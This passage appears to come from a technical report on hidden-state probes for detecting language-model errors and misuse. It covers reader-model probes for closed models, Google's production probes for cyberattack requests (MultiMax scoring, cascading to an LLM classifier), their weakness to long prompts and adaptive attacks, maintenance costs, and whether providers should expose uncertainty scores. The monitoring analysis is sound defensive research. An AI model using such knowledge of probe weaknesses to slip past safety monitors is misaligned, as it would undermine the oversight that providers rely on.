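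Suppose the writer gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The reader can answer 600 of the questions. The writer makes 20 errors on those, and the probe separates all 20 from the right answers. The other 80 errors are among the remaining 400 answers, and the probe gives all 400 the same middling score. The AUROC is 0.86, which looks good, but the customer can catch those 80 errors only by also flagging 320 right answers.

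The available tests are encouraging when the model that wrote the text is open. Tan and colleagues found that probes on small reader models did almost as well as probes on the writer itself, and Obeso and colleagues found only small losses when a probe on one open model scored another's text. The gap in knowledge between a small open reader and a leading closed model is probably much larger than in these tests.

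There is much less evidence on text written by closed models. Sriramanan and colleagues' Hidden Score was close to chance at detecting errors that GPT-3 had inserted into texts, but it is a fixed formula rather than a trained probe, and deliberately inserted errors may differ from a model's ordinary mistakes. None of these studies tests a probe trained on a reader model's hidden states on answers from a current closed model.

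The customer could also train the reader's probe to predict the writer's semantic entropy, since the discrete form can be computed from sampled text alone. The probe would then learn which questions make the writer's answers vary. This may not require a large reader. A good baseline would be the small text encoder that Seo and colleagues used to predict errors from only the questions.

The reader also can't use reasoning that the provider hides. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes reasoning that the company's service returns in encrypted form, so a reader would see the final answer without the steps that led to it. Those steps may contain the first sign of a mistake.

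### Probes on live traffic

Google already runs probes on hidden states in a commercial service, but to detect misuse rather than factual errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using hidden states from a middle layer as the model processes the prompt. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

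The main alternative was to have another language model check every prompt, which could double the cost of the service if that model were as capable as the first. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the prompt to Flash otherwise. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

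Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe scores every token and averages the results, so a long harmless passage can hide a short harmful one. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.2 in a 50-token prompt but −0.99 in a 10,000-token prompt. One of the new designs, MultiMax, uses the highest score instead:

$$f=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_k\cdot y_j)$$

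Here *y*ⱼ is token *j*'s hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it, and each *v*ₖ is a list of trained weights. The extra harmless tokens no longer dilute the score, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues avoided training on long prompts because it raised training costs more than tenfold. With 4,096 components of two bytes each, one layer's hidden states for a 100,000-token prompt take 0.8 gigabytes of memory. Training an SEP avoids this problem because it requires storing only one token's hidden state per question, about 8 kilobytes. The probe could still do badly at the end of a long conversation if all its training questions were short.

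This work is good evidence that it is practical for a provider to run probes on every query. It is weaker evidence about how accurate a probe for factual errors would be, because a request for help with an attack is often recognisable from the prompt, while the accuracy of an answer depends on facts outside the text. Some people also try to evade misuse probes, whereas most users have no reason to fool an uncertainty score. Kramár and colleagues' methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

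OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 generates output, and sometimes pauses the output for several seconds while they check it. OpenAI doesn't say in its guide whether the classifiers use hidden states, but a linear probe alone wouldn't need such a long pause.

### Running and maintaining a probe

An operator with full access still has to get the hidden states out of the software that serves the model. Developers design this software to return tokens quickly, and it may have no option to export hidden states. Running the probe inside the server and returning only the score avoids moving large vectors between machines, but someone has to write and maintain that code.

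Each model also needs its own probe. Kossen and colleagues needed 22,000 generated answers for each short-answer probe. At that rate, SEPs for the five GPT-6 models in OpenAI's guide would take 110,000 answers. That is a small number for a large provider, but the work has to be repeated for every new version. GPT-6.1 Terra also has six levels of reasoning effort, and a threshold chosen at one level may not suit another.

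Getting one good probe may take several training runs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with different random starting weights varied widely in quality, especially the non-linear ones, so they recommend training many and choosing the one that does best on validation data. Linear probes should need fewer runs.

### Whether providers should offer a score

A provider could calculate an uncertainty score itself and return it with each answer. The extra computation would be negligible, and customers who used token probabilities to measure confidence would have a replacement. A single number also reveals far less about a model than a list of token probabilities, so a provider that withdrew the probabilities to protect its model could still offer the score.

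OpenAI and Google give no reasons for their restrictions in the guides and forum replies above. One plausible reason is to make their models harder to copy, because a competitor can learn more from token probabilities than from text alone. Preventing copying is a weaker reason to withhold an uncertainty score.

A stronger reason is that the score could mislead customers. A score calibrated on trivia could be badly wrong for a law firm's questions, and customers might treat a low uncertainty score as a guarantee that the answer is correct. A model update could also change the scores, so that thresholds customers had already chosen no longer worked. The provider would have to publish test results for each version and tell customers about changes in advance.

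Providers may also have commercial reasons to withhold the score. Showing uncertainty could make a product look less reliable than a competitor's, even if its answers were better. Customers could also use the score to send difficult questions to another company's model.

A provider could reduce the calibration problem by fitting a separate probe for each customer. The customer would upload questions with reference answers. The provider would generate and grade the model's replies, then train a correctness probe on its own servers. A few hundred questions might be enough. The customer would get scores suited to its own work without seeing any hidden states. The provider could repeat the process automatically after each model update.
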